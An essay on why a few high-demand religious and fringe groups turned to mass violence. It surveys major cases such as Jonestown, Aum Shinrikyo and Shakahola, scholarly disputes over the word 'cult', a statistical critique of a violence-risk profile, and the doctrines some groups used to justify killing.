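# When High-Demand Groups Turn to Violence or Weapons-Building

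## High-demand groups and the main cases of violence

A high-demand group asks its members for unusually large commitments of time, money, obedience or separation from outsiders. A few of these groups, out of many thousands, have killed. In November 1978 more than 900 people died at and near Jonestown, the settlement that the Peoples Temple, an American church, had built in Guyana. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Most of the groups that killed were religious, and most had formed around one or two leaders who members believed had extraordinary gifts. Scholars have studied these cases for decades and still disagree about why these groups killed when others with similar beliefs and leaders did not.

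### The basic terms

The phrase "high-demand" comes from the sociology of religion. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to Dean Kelley's 1972 book *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing*. Kelley used "high demand movements" as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that helps researchers classify cases that don't fit neatly. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners had adopted the phrase as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". Laycock argues that the two terms are now synonyms, and that the newer one lets writers keep the old prejudice while sounding like experts. This is a good objection to using the phrase to imply harm. In its plain sense, though, the phrase describes only how much a group asks of its members, so it also covers groups such as enclosed convents.

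Most scholars of religion use the term "new religious movement" (NRM) for the recent, unconventional religious groups popularly called cults, but they agree less about what makes a movement new. Harvey sets out the main positions in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*. J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, thinks these movements share no beliefs or practices, but that a society's dominant forces push all of them to its fringe. The sociologist Eileen Barker focuses on their members, most of whom are converts. She thinks new religions therefore tend to have enthusiastic members, a sharp line between "us" and "them", a charismatic leader, and a readiness to change quickly. By her test, the Unification Church and Scientology no longer fully fit the label, because their founders are dead and later generations have grown up inside them.

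The word "religious" is also a problem because many NRMs are not religious in the traditional sense, as the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements* points out. Some mix in therapy, technology or business. The Zizians, a small circle that formed in California, drew their ideas more from online philosophy than from any scripture, so "high-demand group" describes them much better than "new religious movement."

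Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts. The concept comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) from legal authority, which people obey because they accept the rules that put someone in office, and from traditional authority, which draws on long custom. The definition depends on how followers regard the leader, not on whether the gifts are real, so Weber could list Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example while allowing that he might have been a swindler. The leader treats followers' recognition as a duty and considers it wrong to withhold it.

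Weber also described the people around such a leader, whom the leader calls to service because they seem to have gifts of their own. Unlike officials, they have no salary, career or fixed area of responsibility. No body of rules governs their dealings with the leader, who can step in at any moment. In a high-demand group these people make up the inner circle, the small set of trusted members who carry out the leader's decisions and often share in making them. These features are not unique to dangerous groups, since Weber's examples include healers and war heroes.

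### Why scholars dispute the word "cult"

The Latin *cultus* meant the worship of a particular figure, and archaeologists still use "cult" in that sense. Harvey links the hostile sense to nineteenth-century Protestants, who attacked Mormons, Spiritualists and others as heretics. Sociologists then tried to make it a technical term. In 1932 Howard Becker classified cults alongside sects, denominations and established churches, and in 1946 J. Milton Yinger reserved the word for groups that break with a society's main traditions, as opposed to sects, which split from a church. In the 1960s, large numbers of young people in the West joined unfamiliar movements. Worried families, churches and journalists took up the word, and its technical meaning was lost. Richardson, who has written a history of the term, discusses proposals to keep it out of scholarship and court proceedings because its meaning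 has become so confused and negative.

One complaint about the word "cult" is that it is vague. It may refer to a controlling environment, a dishonest leader, strange beliefs or merely disagreeable politics, and Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, conclude that scholars do better to ask what the speaker means. Another complaint is that the word prejudges the group. Moore (2018), in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, observes that people reserve it for religions they disapprove of. Moore prefers to speak of "cult-like behavior", which also occurs in college fraternities and sales teams. Some scholars also fear that the label makes it easier for governments to use excessive force against a group.

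Other researchers defend the word because it is negative. According to Harvey, Rod Dubrow-Marshall wants a label that warns people about manipulation and coercion, and would apply it to street gangs and terrorist organisations as readily as to religions. Dubrow-Marshall does not think new religions are more likely than other organisations to deserve it. Even Thomas and Graham-Hyde accept that the word helps survivors of abuse describe what happened to them.

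In 2025 the Australian state of Victoria opened a parliamentary inquiry into "cults and organised fringe groups". Thompson and Doherty (2025), two scholars of religion and law, told the inquiry that its language about cults was empirically invalid. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high‑control groups* (2026) also rejects "cult" for use in legislation, on the grounds that the word has no agreed definition and draws attention to a group's beliefs when the harm lies in its actions. The committee used the term "coercive high-control groups" instead, and recommended a new criminal offence of group-based coercion.

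### Four kinds of outcome

Bromley and Melton's *Violence and Religion in Perspective* covers only collective violence, which people commit in the name of a movement, or of an agency trying to control it, and justify by the purposes of that movement or agency. This definition excludes crimes that members commit for private reasons, such as killing a spouse in a quarrel. Collective violence and the preparations for it take four forms.

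- **Deaths within the group.** Members kill themselves, or other members kill them.
- **Attacks on outsiders.** Members attack neighbours, critics, officials or strangers. Defectors, meaning former members who have left, belong here too, although the group may still regard them as its own.
- **Deaths in a clash with the state.** People on either side die in a raid, a siege or a shoot-out.
- **Capability-building.** The group works in an organised way to gain the weapons, skills, money or premises needed to cause large-scale harm. An attack may or may not follow. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an armed American group, surrendered to federal agents.

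A single event can belong under several of these headings, because they separately describe who died, who killed them, and what the group had prepared beforehand. At Jonestown, gunmen from the Peoples Temple murdered a visiting congressman and four other people at an airstrip, and the mass poisoning of the settlement followed within hours, so the case involves both an attack on outsiders and deaths within the group. Near Waco, Texas, in 1993, most of the Branch Davidians died during a federal assault on their home, which makes it a clash with the state, but Bromley and Melton class the deaths as "murder-suicides". Aum Shinrikyo killed its own members before it killed outsiders, and it also manufactured the gas it used.

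Suicide and murder are just as hard to tell apart. Harvey describes the members of a Kenyan church who died in the Shakahola forest as having starved themselves, apparently at the direction of their leader, Paul Mackenzie. But a Kenyan court sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison in November 2026 for the murders of 190 children and one adult, according to CBS News' *Doomsday cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (2026). Small children cannot choose to die for a belief, so "mass suicide" is a poor name for any event in which they were among the dead. The term fits Heaven's Gate, where all the dead were adults, far better than Jonestown, where some 300 were minors.

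### The main cases

Scholars of new religions tend to focus on six cases, which Harvey calls the "big six": Jonestown, the Branch Davidians, the Solar Temple, Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God. Harvey expects Shakahola to join them. Bromley and Melton also count the Manson Family as a benchmark, and they place the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh's followers at Rajneeshpuram in Oregon among the groups that moved towards such violence. The Zizians are the most recent addition.

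| Group | Date | Place | Deaths | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manson Family, a commune around Charles Manson | 1969 | Los Angeles area, California | 9 | Attacks on outsiders |
| Peoples Temple, the church of Jim Jones | November 1978 | Jonestown and nearby, Guyana | More than 900 | Deaths within the group; attack on outsiders |
| Rajneeshpuram, a commune of Rajneesh's followers | 1984 | The Dalles, Oregon | None; about 750 people fell ill | Attack on outsiders; capability-building |
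| Branch Davidians, an Adventist offshoot under David Koresh | February–April 1993 | Near Waco, Texas | About 80 members and 4 federal agents | Clash with the state; deaths within the group |
| Order of the Solar Temple, an esoteric order | 1994–1997 | Switzerland, Canada, France | 74 | Deaths within the group |
| Aum Shinrikyo, the movement of Shoko Asahara | 1989–1995 | Tokyo, Matsumoto and elsewhere, Japan | More than 20 from two nerve-gas attacks, besides other killings | Capability-building; attacks on outsiders; deaths within the group |
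| Heaven's Gate, a group that hoped to reach a "next level" of existence | March 1997 | Rancho Santa Fe, California | 39 | Deaths within the group |
| Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Catholic offshoot | March 2000 | Kanungu and other sites, Uganda | Several hundred; counts differ | Deaths within the group |
| Good News International Church, the church of Paul Mackenzie | 2023, when the deaths came to light | Shakahola forest, Kenya | More than 400 | Deaths within the group |
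| Zizians, a circle around a blogger known as Ziz | 2022–2025 | California, Pennsylvania, Vermont | 6 linked to the group, 2 of them associates | Alleged attacks on outsiders; clash with the state |

The death counts differ in what they cover and how certain they are. The Kenyan figure includes every death linked to the church and is more than twice the number of murders for which Mackenzie was sentenced. The Ugandan figure is the least certain, and Bromley and Melton thought there was too little information on that case for a meaningful analysis. Death counts also don't measure what a group was able to do. Rajneesh's followers killed nobody but carried out a biological attack on the local community, which the Peoples Temple never attempted.

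### Two camps of researchers

Most of what is known about these groups comes from two camps of researchers who were in open dispute during the 1980s and 1990s, a period scholars call the "cult wars". One camp, whose field is now called cultic studies, consists mostly of psychologists, counsellors and other mental health professionals, many of whom have former members as patients or clients. The other consists mainly of sociologists, historians and scholars of religion who study new religious movements and describe each movement as a whole, much as they would an established church. Moore, who belongs to the second camp, compares the difference to that between asking a victim of an abusive priest about the Catholic Church and asking an entire congregation.

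Researchers in cultic studies think the sociologists overlook what happens to individuals. Many of them build on the work of the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who in 1961 described eight features of "thought reform", including control of a person's surroundings, compulsory confession and a demand for purity. If a group can shape its members' judgement in this way, their saying they are content is weak evidence that the group is not harming them. These researchers say the sociologists believed contented members and dismissed people who had left. Some sociologists called former members' accounts "atrocity stories". Critics also say sociologists have neglected research on violent families that explains why people stay with those who abuse them.

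The sociologists reply that their opponents overlook everybody who was not harmed. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* describes a scale for measuring psychological abuse in groups, which came from a study of 308 former members of 101 groups. The study's four factors were compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Of the people who answered the Victorian inquiry's questionnaire, 94.9% reported psychological harm. Figures like these describe harm when it occurs but don't measure how common it is, since people who left quietly and without a grievance have little reason to come forward. Sociologists also point out that most movements lose members at a high rate, which is hard to reconcile with irresistible control. Barker calls brainwashing "little more than a metaphor" for the speaker's dislike of a conversion. However, the fact that people drift away from a city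 meeting house proves little about people in a remote settlement who have handed over their savings and passports.

The camps also disagree about the causes of violence. Sociologists of new religions have developed models in which internal factors, such as doctrine, leader and organisation, interact with external ones, such as police, press and organised opponents. They fault cultic studies for looking only inside the group and for playing down opponents' actions, including kidnapping members to "deprogram" them.

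The two camps have moved closer together. Thomas and Graham-Hyde concede that scholars of religion should have taken more care to understand former members. Harvey, who quotes them on their field's past overreliance on "insider experience", also writes from inside the field, having worked since 2001 at Inform, a British charity that Barker founded to provide information on minority religions. Inform and the International Cultic Studies Association, the main body on the other side, now do much the same daily work. Both draw enquirers' attention to potentially harmful practices and do not hand out a list of cults.

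Better relations do not fill the gaps in the record, though. Harvey reviewed about 200 movements that Inform's database had marked for allegations of abuse and found that most of the sources were media reports. The gaps are worse for the deadliest cases. Barker's rule is to hear from members, former members and outsiders, but most of the committed members at Jonestown and in Heaven's Gate died, and the surviving witnesses are largely people who had left, were elsewhere at the time, or escaped.

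## How rare violence is, and what separates violent groups from peaceful ones

J. Gordon Melton and David Bromley count about twenty new religions that took part in multiple homicides or suicides in the last years of the twentieth century. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements and Violence* gives a similar figure, fewer than two dozen groups since the 1970s. Bromley and Melton call the violent cases a tiny proportion of the more than 2,000 religious groups in the United States and the larger number elsewhere. Twenty out of 2,000 is 1 percent, which is a first estimate of the base rate (the share of all comparable groups that turn violent).

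The two numbers aren't really comparable. The violent groups include Aum Shinrikyo, which was Japanese, while the 2,000 are all in the United States. The violent groups also accumulated over decades, whereas the 2,000 are the groups that existed at one moment, which leaves out those that had already broken up quietly. Correcting either mismatch would push the rate below 1 percent. Other corrections would raise it. About half of the American groups date from before 1960, and many of the 2,000 presumably ask little of their members, so counting only recent high-demand groups would give a much smaller total. Very small groups also make the rate unreliable, because a group of a dozen people tends to be recorded only if somebody dies. At best, 1 percent gives the order of magnitude.

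The sociologist Stephen Kent objects that Melton and Bromley do not name the twenty groups they count, and that they leave out failed attempts at killing, such as shoot-outs, bombings and poisonings in which nobody died. They require several deaths, so the biological attack from Rajneeshpuram does not count. Kent also considers a wider definition of violence, the use or threat of force that causes harm or abuse. This includes corporal punishment, denial of medical care, sexual assault, punitive diets and private punishment programmes, and Kent thinks that under this definition there are too many violent new religions to count.

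Kent is right about the harm, and anyone deciding whether to join a group should care more about the wide definition than the narrow one. But a definition that covers both beating a child and gassing a subway cannot help explain why so few groups commit mass killings. To explain that, it makes more sense to keep the narrow definition and add serious attempts at mass harm, which means including Rajneeshpuram again.

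Public impressions, by contrast, exaggerate how common violence is. The encyclopedia entry says that journalists are more likely to mention a person's religion when it is unfamiliar, and that rumours of coming violence get wide coverage while the news that none occurred gets almost none. Press reports warned of mass suicide by Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group then living in Texas, but it did not happen. Introvigne (2018), introducing a journal issue also called *New Religious Movements and Violence*, distinguishes the violence that new religions commit from the violence they suffer and the violence that others wrongly attribute to them. A count that combines all three will be too high. The encyclopedia entry reports many abductions of members, armed attacks on groups and provocative police actions, and says that in virtually all of these cases the groups went to court instead of retaliating.

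Melton and Bromley reject four common beliefs: that violence involving new religions is pervasive, that new religions are prone to violence, that they provoke it, and that nobody can avert it. The counts are enough to refute the first. They are weaker evidence against the second, because neither count compares new religions with older churches or with secular groups of the same size and age, as a fair test would. The other two beliefs concern how conflicts develop, and Melton and Bromley argue that most violent episodes grow out of exchanges between a group and its opponents, in which either side can escalate or back down. They also warn against using the extreme cases as templates for other groups.

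### Internal and external causes

Thomas Robbins, a sociologist of religion, classifies the proposed causes of violence in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2002) as internal or external to the group, and as cultural or social. Belief in a coming apocalypse, for example, is internal and cultural. A "totalistic" organisation, which tries to govern every part of its members' lives, is internal and social. Under the same scheme, a police raid would be external and social, and a widespread belief that all cults end in mass suicide would be external and cultural.

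Robbins concentrates on the internal side, though he insists that the two sides interact. Since a great many movements have apocalyptic beliefs and totalistic organisation, he looks for the particular versions that make a group volatile. Among beliefs he picks out catastrophic millennialism, which expects an evil present order to perish soon and give way to a perfect one. Among features of organisation he picks out several:

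- The group builds commitment through irreversible acts and shared risks.
- It stops reaching out for converts, which leaves members more isolated and cuts off negative feedback.
- Its leader tightens control, manufactures crises, treats followers as objects and hears no criticism.

Even this finer list does not let anyone predict which groups will kill. Robbins points out that many peaceful movements share the same elements, and even some of the same combinations. He says only that apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leadership and a totalistic setting may be necessary but not sufficient for the more spectacular kinds of violence, and most groups that have them won't reach that point.

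Other scholars' models weigh internal and external causes differently. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter names four conditions: the group's isolation, the leader's grandiosity and paranoia, absolute control over members, and government mismanagement, by which he means officials' failure to act early enough. The sociologists John Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh list similar traits, but think these lead to violence only when a coalition of opponents, officials and journalists comes into conflict with the group. In Bromley's model, conflict escalates in stages, and either side can bring on the final crisis. The encyclopedia entry that compares the three models treats the Branch Davidians as the case that outsiders did most to provoke, Heaven's Gate as mainly internal and the Solar Temple as mixed. If that is right, no single balance of internal and external causes will fit all the cases.

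Scholars still debate the relative importance of the two kinds of cause, and *Re-Examining Collective Religious Violence at Rajneeshpuram* (2024) returns to the question. Connah (2021), in *Violence and New Religious Movements*, compares the Peoples Temple with Aum Shinrikyo and proposes looking at perceived pressure and the tension between what a prophetic leader taught and what members could see happening. Perceived pressure doesn't fit neatly on either side of Robbins's division, because opponents may supply the pressure but the group judges how threatening it is, and a frightened group may greatly overestimate it.

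### A comparison with peaceful groups

Galanter based his model on four violent groups, and the other two models are each based on five. Studying only violent groups can show what they have in common, but not how they differ from peaceful ones, which may have the same features just as often. To learn whether a feature matters, a researcher also has to look for it in peaceful groups, using the same method.

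*Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a master's thesis by two US Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares violent movements with peaceful ones. Its appendix lists 52 movements active since 1945, 8 violent and 44 peaceful, taken from two university databases. The violent ones are Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate, the Solar Temple, the Ugandan Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, the Nation of Yahweh, and MOVE, a communal group whose message was mostly about race.

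Taylor and Struve took ten attributes that other researchers had linked to violence and scored every group from 0 to 5 on each. They calibrated the scale using four groups they had studied closely: Aum, the Branch Davidians, the Peoples Temple and, as the peaceful example, Scientology. On charismatic leadership, for instance, Shoko Asahara, David Koresh and Jim Jones all scored 5, and Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, scored 2. Taylor and Struve then compared the average scores of violent and peaceful groups with t-tests, which check whether a difference between two averages is larger than would be likely by chance.

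| Attribute | Violent groups (average) | Peaceful groups (average) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic denouement | 4.0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Apocalyptic teachings | 3.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Isolation | 3.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Supernatural claims | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Fragility (members splitting off or leaving) | 2.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Charismatic leader | 4.3 | 2.0 | Yes |
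| Leader's absolute authority | 3.1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Repression by the state | 1.8 | 0.9 | No |
| New religion or new teachings | 3.0 | 2.3 | No |

Taylor and Struve also measured how similar each group was to every other. When they linked groups that were at least 75 percent similar, all eight violent groups fell into one cluster with seven peaceful ones. This analysis ignored how strongly a group showed an attribute, so a score of 1 counted the same as a 5. In a second analysis, they counted only scores of 2 or more and lowered the threshold to 67.5 percent. MOVE dropped out of the cluster, which then held seven violent and six peaceful groups. They concluded that a new movement that falls into this cluster has at least a 50 percent chance of becoming violent.

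The study has serious flaws, and Taylor and Struve call its subjective scoring the biggest limitation. They knew which groups had killed when they scored them, and the top of the scale largely described three violent groups. The result on state repression depends heavily on their judgement. They gave the Branch Davidians only 2, the same as Aum and the Peoples Temple, because they judged that trouble with the state began when these groups started breaking laws. They gave Scientology 4. A scorer who considered a federal raid and a 51-day siege heavy repression would give the Branch Davidians a 5, which alone would raise the violent groups' average from 1.75 to about 2.1. With so few violent groups, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that repression makes no difference.

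The largest difference in the table is for "dramatic denouement", but this marker partly records the outcome it is supposed to predict. Bromley used the term for the point at which a group or its opponents attempt a final settling of accounts. Taylor and Struve's scoring rule describes groups that feel something has to give and so "act out violently in some form". A group that never did so could hardly score high, and the 44 peaceful groups have only about five points between them. The marker would therefore be of little use in assessing a group that had not yet acted violently.

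Many of the peaceful groups, such as Deepak Chopra's following, Transcendental Meditation and the Universal Life Church, also make the comparison too easy. Almost any commune looks strict and isolated beside them, so the averages mostly show that the violent groups were high-demand groups. Comparing violent high-demand groups with peaceful ones would be more useful. The thesis allows a rough version of this in its figures for the second cluster, where the peaceful groups resembled the violent ones. (These figures count up to seven peaceful groups, although the text gives six.) Most of the familiar markers did little to separate violent from peaceful groups in this cluster. Strict rules were present in seven violent and seven peaceful groups, and a charismatic leader in six violent and seven peaceful. Apocalyptic teaching and isolation each appeared in six violent groups and four peaceful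 ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Only dramatic denouement differed sharply, appearing in seven violent groups and one peaceful one.

The same figures are some evidence against the claim that apocalyptic belief is necessary for violence. According to Taylor and Struve, MOVE had no apocalyptic teachings, and one of the other seven violent groups scored below 2 on this measure. Robbins could answer that he meant only the most spectacular episodes. Still, anyone who ruled out groups without an apocalyptic doctrine would have missed two of the eight violent ones.

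Taylor and Struve's classification of violent groups also has problems. They class the Children of God as peaceful, although Kent describes how the policies of its leader, David Berg, encouraged physical and sexual assaults on women and children. Rajneesh's followers and the Manson Family do not appear in the appendix.

### What a matching profile is worth

The 50 percent figure applies only to this sample. Eight of the 52 groups in the thesis, or 15 percent, were violent. That share is high because the databases likely included all the famous violent groups but missed most obscure peaceful ones. Taylor and Struve also tried several thresholds and chose the one that best separated out the peaceful groups, so the cluster fits these 52 groups better than it would fit new ones.

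Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a base rate with a piece of evidence, gives a more realistic number. Suppose that 1 percent of groups turn violent, that the profile fits every violent group, and that it fits about 16 percent of peaceful ones, which is the seven out of 44 in the first cluster. Out of 1,000 groups, 10 will turn violent, and all 10 fit. Of the other 990, about 158 also fit. An observer who knows only that a group fits therefore has 168 candidates, of which 10 are violent, and 10 out of 168 is about 6 percent. In symbols:

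P(violent | fits) = (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 0.06

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is the number nobody knows well.

| Share of all groups that turn violent | Chance for a group that fits the profile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 25 percent |
| 15 percent, as in Taylor and Struve's sample | 53 percent |

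In every row, fitting the profile multiplies the odds of violence by about six. If the scores can be trusted, the profile is informative, but when violence is very rare, a group that fits it is still unlikely to be violent. The last row is the thesis's own result, and it shows how common violence would have to be for the 50 percent claim to hold.

The 16 percent is also uncertain because it comes from only 44 groups, seven of which fit the profile. The usual 95 percent margin of error runs from about 7 to 30 percent. With a base rate of 1 percent, the chance of violence in a group that fits the profile would then be anywhere from 13 percent down to 3 percent. The profile would also probably miss some violent groups in future. It caught all eight in the sample, but a profile that misses a third of violent groups could produce the same result by chance, and the second version of the analysis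 no longer caught MOVE.

Counting only high-demand groups would raise the base rate of violence without necessarily improving the profile's predictions. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 groups are high-demand and that they include all 168 groups that fit the profile. The base rate rises to 3.3 percent, but the profile now fits more than half of the remaining peaceful groups, and a group that fits still has a 10 in 168 chance of being violent. Only a feature that distinguishes the violent groups among those 168 from the peaceful ones would improve the estimate.

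A 6 percent chance of mass death would be a good reason to pay attention to a group but a poor reason to raid it. About sixteen peaceful groups fit the same description for every violent one, and Taylor and Struve caution that confronting a group of this type may push it into violence.

### What research on extremism adds

Researchers on terrorism face the same difficulty, and some have worked on it with much larger samples. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, argues that the two fields should learn from each other. Recruits to both new religions and terrorist groups tend not to be poor or desperate. They have fewer social ties than other people and join through friends, relatives and intensive personal contact. Dawson also identifies three main internal causes of violence in new religions: strong apocalyptic beliefs, strong investment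 in a charismatic leader, and isolation from the wider society. Like Robbins, he regards the first two as necessary but not sufficient. He wants researchers to stop compiling lists of indicators and study the whole process by which a group becomes radical.

Individual risk factors have the same base-rate problem as group profiles. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) measured how common the supposed risk factors for violent extremism are among 2,108 ordinary people and compared the results with 125 terrorists who had acted alone. Because people may not admit to some risk factors, the researchers compared direct questions with the unmatched count technique, in which each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some people get a list with one sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average totals shows how common it is. Without such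 figures, a trait found in most terrorists' biographies may look like a warning sign when it is just as common in the general population.

A risk factor may also work differently from one kind of violence to another. *Science of Violent Extremism Risk Assessment and Management*, from the British security research centre CREST, notes that drinking often comes immediately before domestic violence. Alcohol abuse is also common in the histories of violent extremists, but some of them may have given up drinking for extremism. Risk factors can differ by place too. Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess used nationally representative surveys in a 2026 study and found that the factors associated with support for terrorism vary from country to country. A profile built mainly on American and European movements may therefore not fit a church in Kenya or Uganda.

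Few studies directly compare people who turned violent with people who held similar views but did not. Stefanska (2026), who compared violent and non-violent extremist offenders in *More Alike Than Unlike*, also describes such research as limited. The study finds that behavioural history, attitudes and psychological factors combine in complicated ways. The comparison is limited because preparing an attack can itself be an offence, so some of the "non-violent" offenders may have been preparing attacks that the police stopped.

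*The Organizational Dynamics of Far-Right Hate Groups in the United States* (Chermak, Freilich and Suttmoeller, 2013) comes closest to a proper test of what separates violent groups from peaceful ones. It compared violent hate groups with non-violent ones and found that older and larger groups were more likely to be violent, as were groups in conflict with others, groups with charismatic leaders, and groups that urged followers to act alone without orders. Groups that published ideological literature were significantly less likely to be violent. This counts against judging danger mainly by how much extreme doctrine a group puts out, though the study doesn't establish whether publishing replaces violence or whether groups that publish were milder to begin with.

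Asal, Chermak and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational-Level Characteristics in Right-Wing Extremist Groups in the United States Over Time*, followed such groups over several years and found partly different results. Large membership was again associated with violence, as were alliances with other extremist groups and a belief in inherent racial superiority. But the more violent organisations had weak or decentralised leadership, or a strong ruling council. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's result on charismatic leadership, the trait that writers on cults stress most, even though the two studies covered the same movement and shared some researchers. Hate groups are also an imperfect guide to groups such as Heaven's Gate, whose members killed only themselves.

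Asal and colleagues also found that organisations that had used violence in one year were more likely to use it the next. Taylor and Struve's ten attributes do not include past violence. Aum Shinrikyo had killed several people before it released gas in the subway, and if the police had pieced together a record of those killings, it would have been a much better indicator of the danger than the group's doctrine or its leader's charisma.

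## Beliefs that permit or require killing

Taylor and Struve found apocalyptic teaching in peaceful groups as well as violent ones, and expecting the end of the world does not in itself require killing. Several of the groups that killed also had more specific teachings about how death would benefit the person who died, or why that person deserved it. Such teachings counter the ordinary objection to killing by denying that death harms the victim, or by treating the harm as deserved or worthwhile.

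### How a doctrine can justify a death

Aum Shinrikyo called killing *poa*, from *phowa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice that people learn from a teacher and use when dying to help their consciousness leave the body and move towards a better rebirth. At first Asahara performed poa as a ritual for people who had already died, but he later changed its meaning. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum taught that anyone who worked against the truth built up bad karma, the moral debt that determines a person's next life, and would spend aeons in hell. In its teaching, killing that person stopped the debt from growing, and if a spiritually superior being did the killing, the victim also gained merit and a better rebirth. Lifton's *Destroying the World to Save It* calls this a doctrine of "altruistic murder".

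Asahara decided who needed this help. Lifton told the writer Lawrence Shainberg in an interview that, as Asahara interpreted the Tibetan tradition, a guru's order to kill meant that the victim's time to die had come. A follower who accepted this would take the order itself as proof that the killing was right, and so had no grounds for objecting. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor whom Asahara chose for one of the murders, said he had felt elated.

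Members of the Solar Temple saw death as a "transit" to a higher place. Battal (2023) writes in *Tanrının Askerleri Versus Şeytanın Köleleri* ("God's soldiers versus the devil's slaves") that they believed they had come to earth on a special mission and would soon leave their bodies and return to their true home. They also believed they would take on a shining form as they left, and that only fire could bring this about. Heaven's Gate members called their bodies "vehicles" and expected their souls to move into perfect extraterrestrial bodies. They called this an exit and did not consider it suicide.

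Although a journey sounds voluntary, Solar Temple members murdered some of the less resolute to help them make the transit, according to Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000). Used this way, the doctrine worked much as poa did, since it allowed one person to decide that another would be better off dead.

Jim Jones presented death as protest. In *1978*, a chapter on Jonestown, Wessinger (2000) traces Jones's phrase "revolutionary suicide" to a 1973 book of that name by Huey Newton of the Black Panthers. Newton meant that a revolutionary should accept the risk of dying in the struggle against oppression, but Jones applied the phrase to members killing themselves so that nobody could break up their community. Small children were not protesting against anything, so people at Jonestown justified killing them by arguing that death would save them from capitalists who would "brainwash"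 them. At the last meeting, speakers also comforted the adults with talk of reincarnation.

Another justification for killing is that outsiders are already condemned. Aum's leaders called the ordinary world a "den of evil" and people who rejected their message "enemies of the truth". As Lifton understands Tibetan teaching, good conduct can always redeem a person, but Asahara taught that bad karma doomed everyone who did not follow him. Many believers in Christian Identity, a racist American form of Christianity, similarly think that Jews are the offspring of Satan and that people of colour are animals. Poa originally concerned one person at a time, but a group that has condemned everyone outside it can apply the same reasoning to a whole city.

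### Catastrophic millennialism and Wessinger's three types

These justifications usually form part of a larger story about the end of the present world. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, defines millennialism as the belief that collective salvation, on earth or in heaven, is imminent. Catastrophic millennialists think people are too corrupt to improve the world, so God or another superhuman agent must destroy it first. Progressive millennialists think people can build a perfect world without that destruction by following a divine plan.

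Catastrophic millennialism includes what Wessinger calls radical dualism, which divides everyone into good and evil, us and them. Many believers fight evil only with prayer. Progressive millennialism can be just as deadly, as Wessinger concedes in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024) after first expecting it to be peaceful. Wessinger now places Mao's Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge in the progressive category, and both killed far more people than any small sect has. These movements share this dualism with violent catastrophic ones, so a search for dangerous beliefs should extend beyond prophecies of doom.

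Wessinger sorts the millennial groups involved in violence into three types.

- **Assaulted groups** come under attack because outsiders think them dangerous. Wessinger's example is the Branch Davidians.
- **Fragile groups** start the violence themselves, to save a goal that is failing because of internal weaknesses and outside opposition. Wessinger includes the Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate.
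- **Revolutionary movements** believe that they must overthrow the existing order by force. The Montana Freemen, an armed Christian Identity group, belonged to one.

A group's "ultimate concern" is the goal that matters more to its members than anything else. Wessinger thinks a catastrophic millennial group is likely to turn violent when its members feel persecuted and also believe they are failing to achieve this goal. Violence becomes more likely still if they give up on saving outsiders and try to save only themselves. The Branch Davidians felt persecuted but did not despair, because each hostile act by federal agents seemed to confirm David Koresh's prophecies.

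In this typology, a belief becomes dangerous when events threaten what the believers most want. The typology is less useful for prediction, because Wessinger assigned each group to a type partly according to who had started the violence and why, which nobody can know beforehand. Groups also change type. Aum had a revolutionary ideology, but Wessinger classes it as fragile because its killings were attempts to protect itself. In the 2024 article, Wessinger suggests that the Branch Davidians probably became fragile in the last minutes of the final assault.

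### From awaiting the end to causing it

A group that expects a catastrophe can wait for it, prepare to survive it, or try to bring it about. Aum's teaching shifted from preventing catastrophe to justifying mass destruction in about three years. In 1987 Asahara taught that Aum could prevent the disaster if enough people became enlightened. Too few did, and in February 1990 Aum's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election. That spring Asahara announced that the catastrophe was now inevitable, that only his followers would survive, and that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. Members began trying to make biological weapons at about the same time. Asahara later moved the date of the final war forward from 1999 to 1997, and then to 1995.

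Robert Lifton, the psychiatrist who described "thought reform", thinks the last of these steps was new with Aum. He told Shainberg that groups on every continent embrace the idea of the end of the world, but that Aum "actively sought to bring it about". In his account, Aum's followers hated the world and saw everything outside the group as defiled, so destroying it was a way of cleansing it, and the end of the world became part of salvation. They surrendered themselves so completely to the guru that they came to share his grandiosity, and believed they would lead whatever came afterwards. Modern weapons allowed them to act on an old fantasy. According to Lifton, Aum planned to make seventy tons of the nerve gas sarin and spray it over Tokyo from a helicopter in November 1995, hoping to start a third world war.

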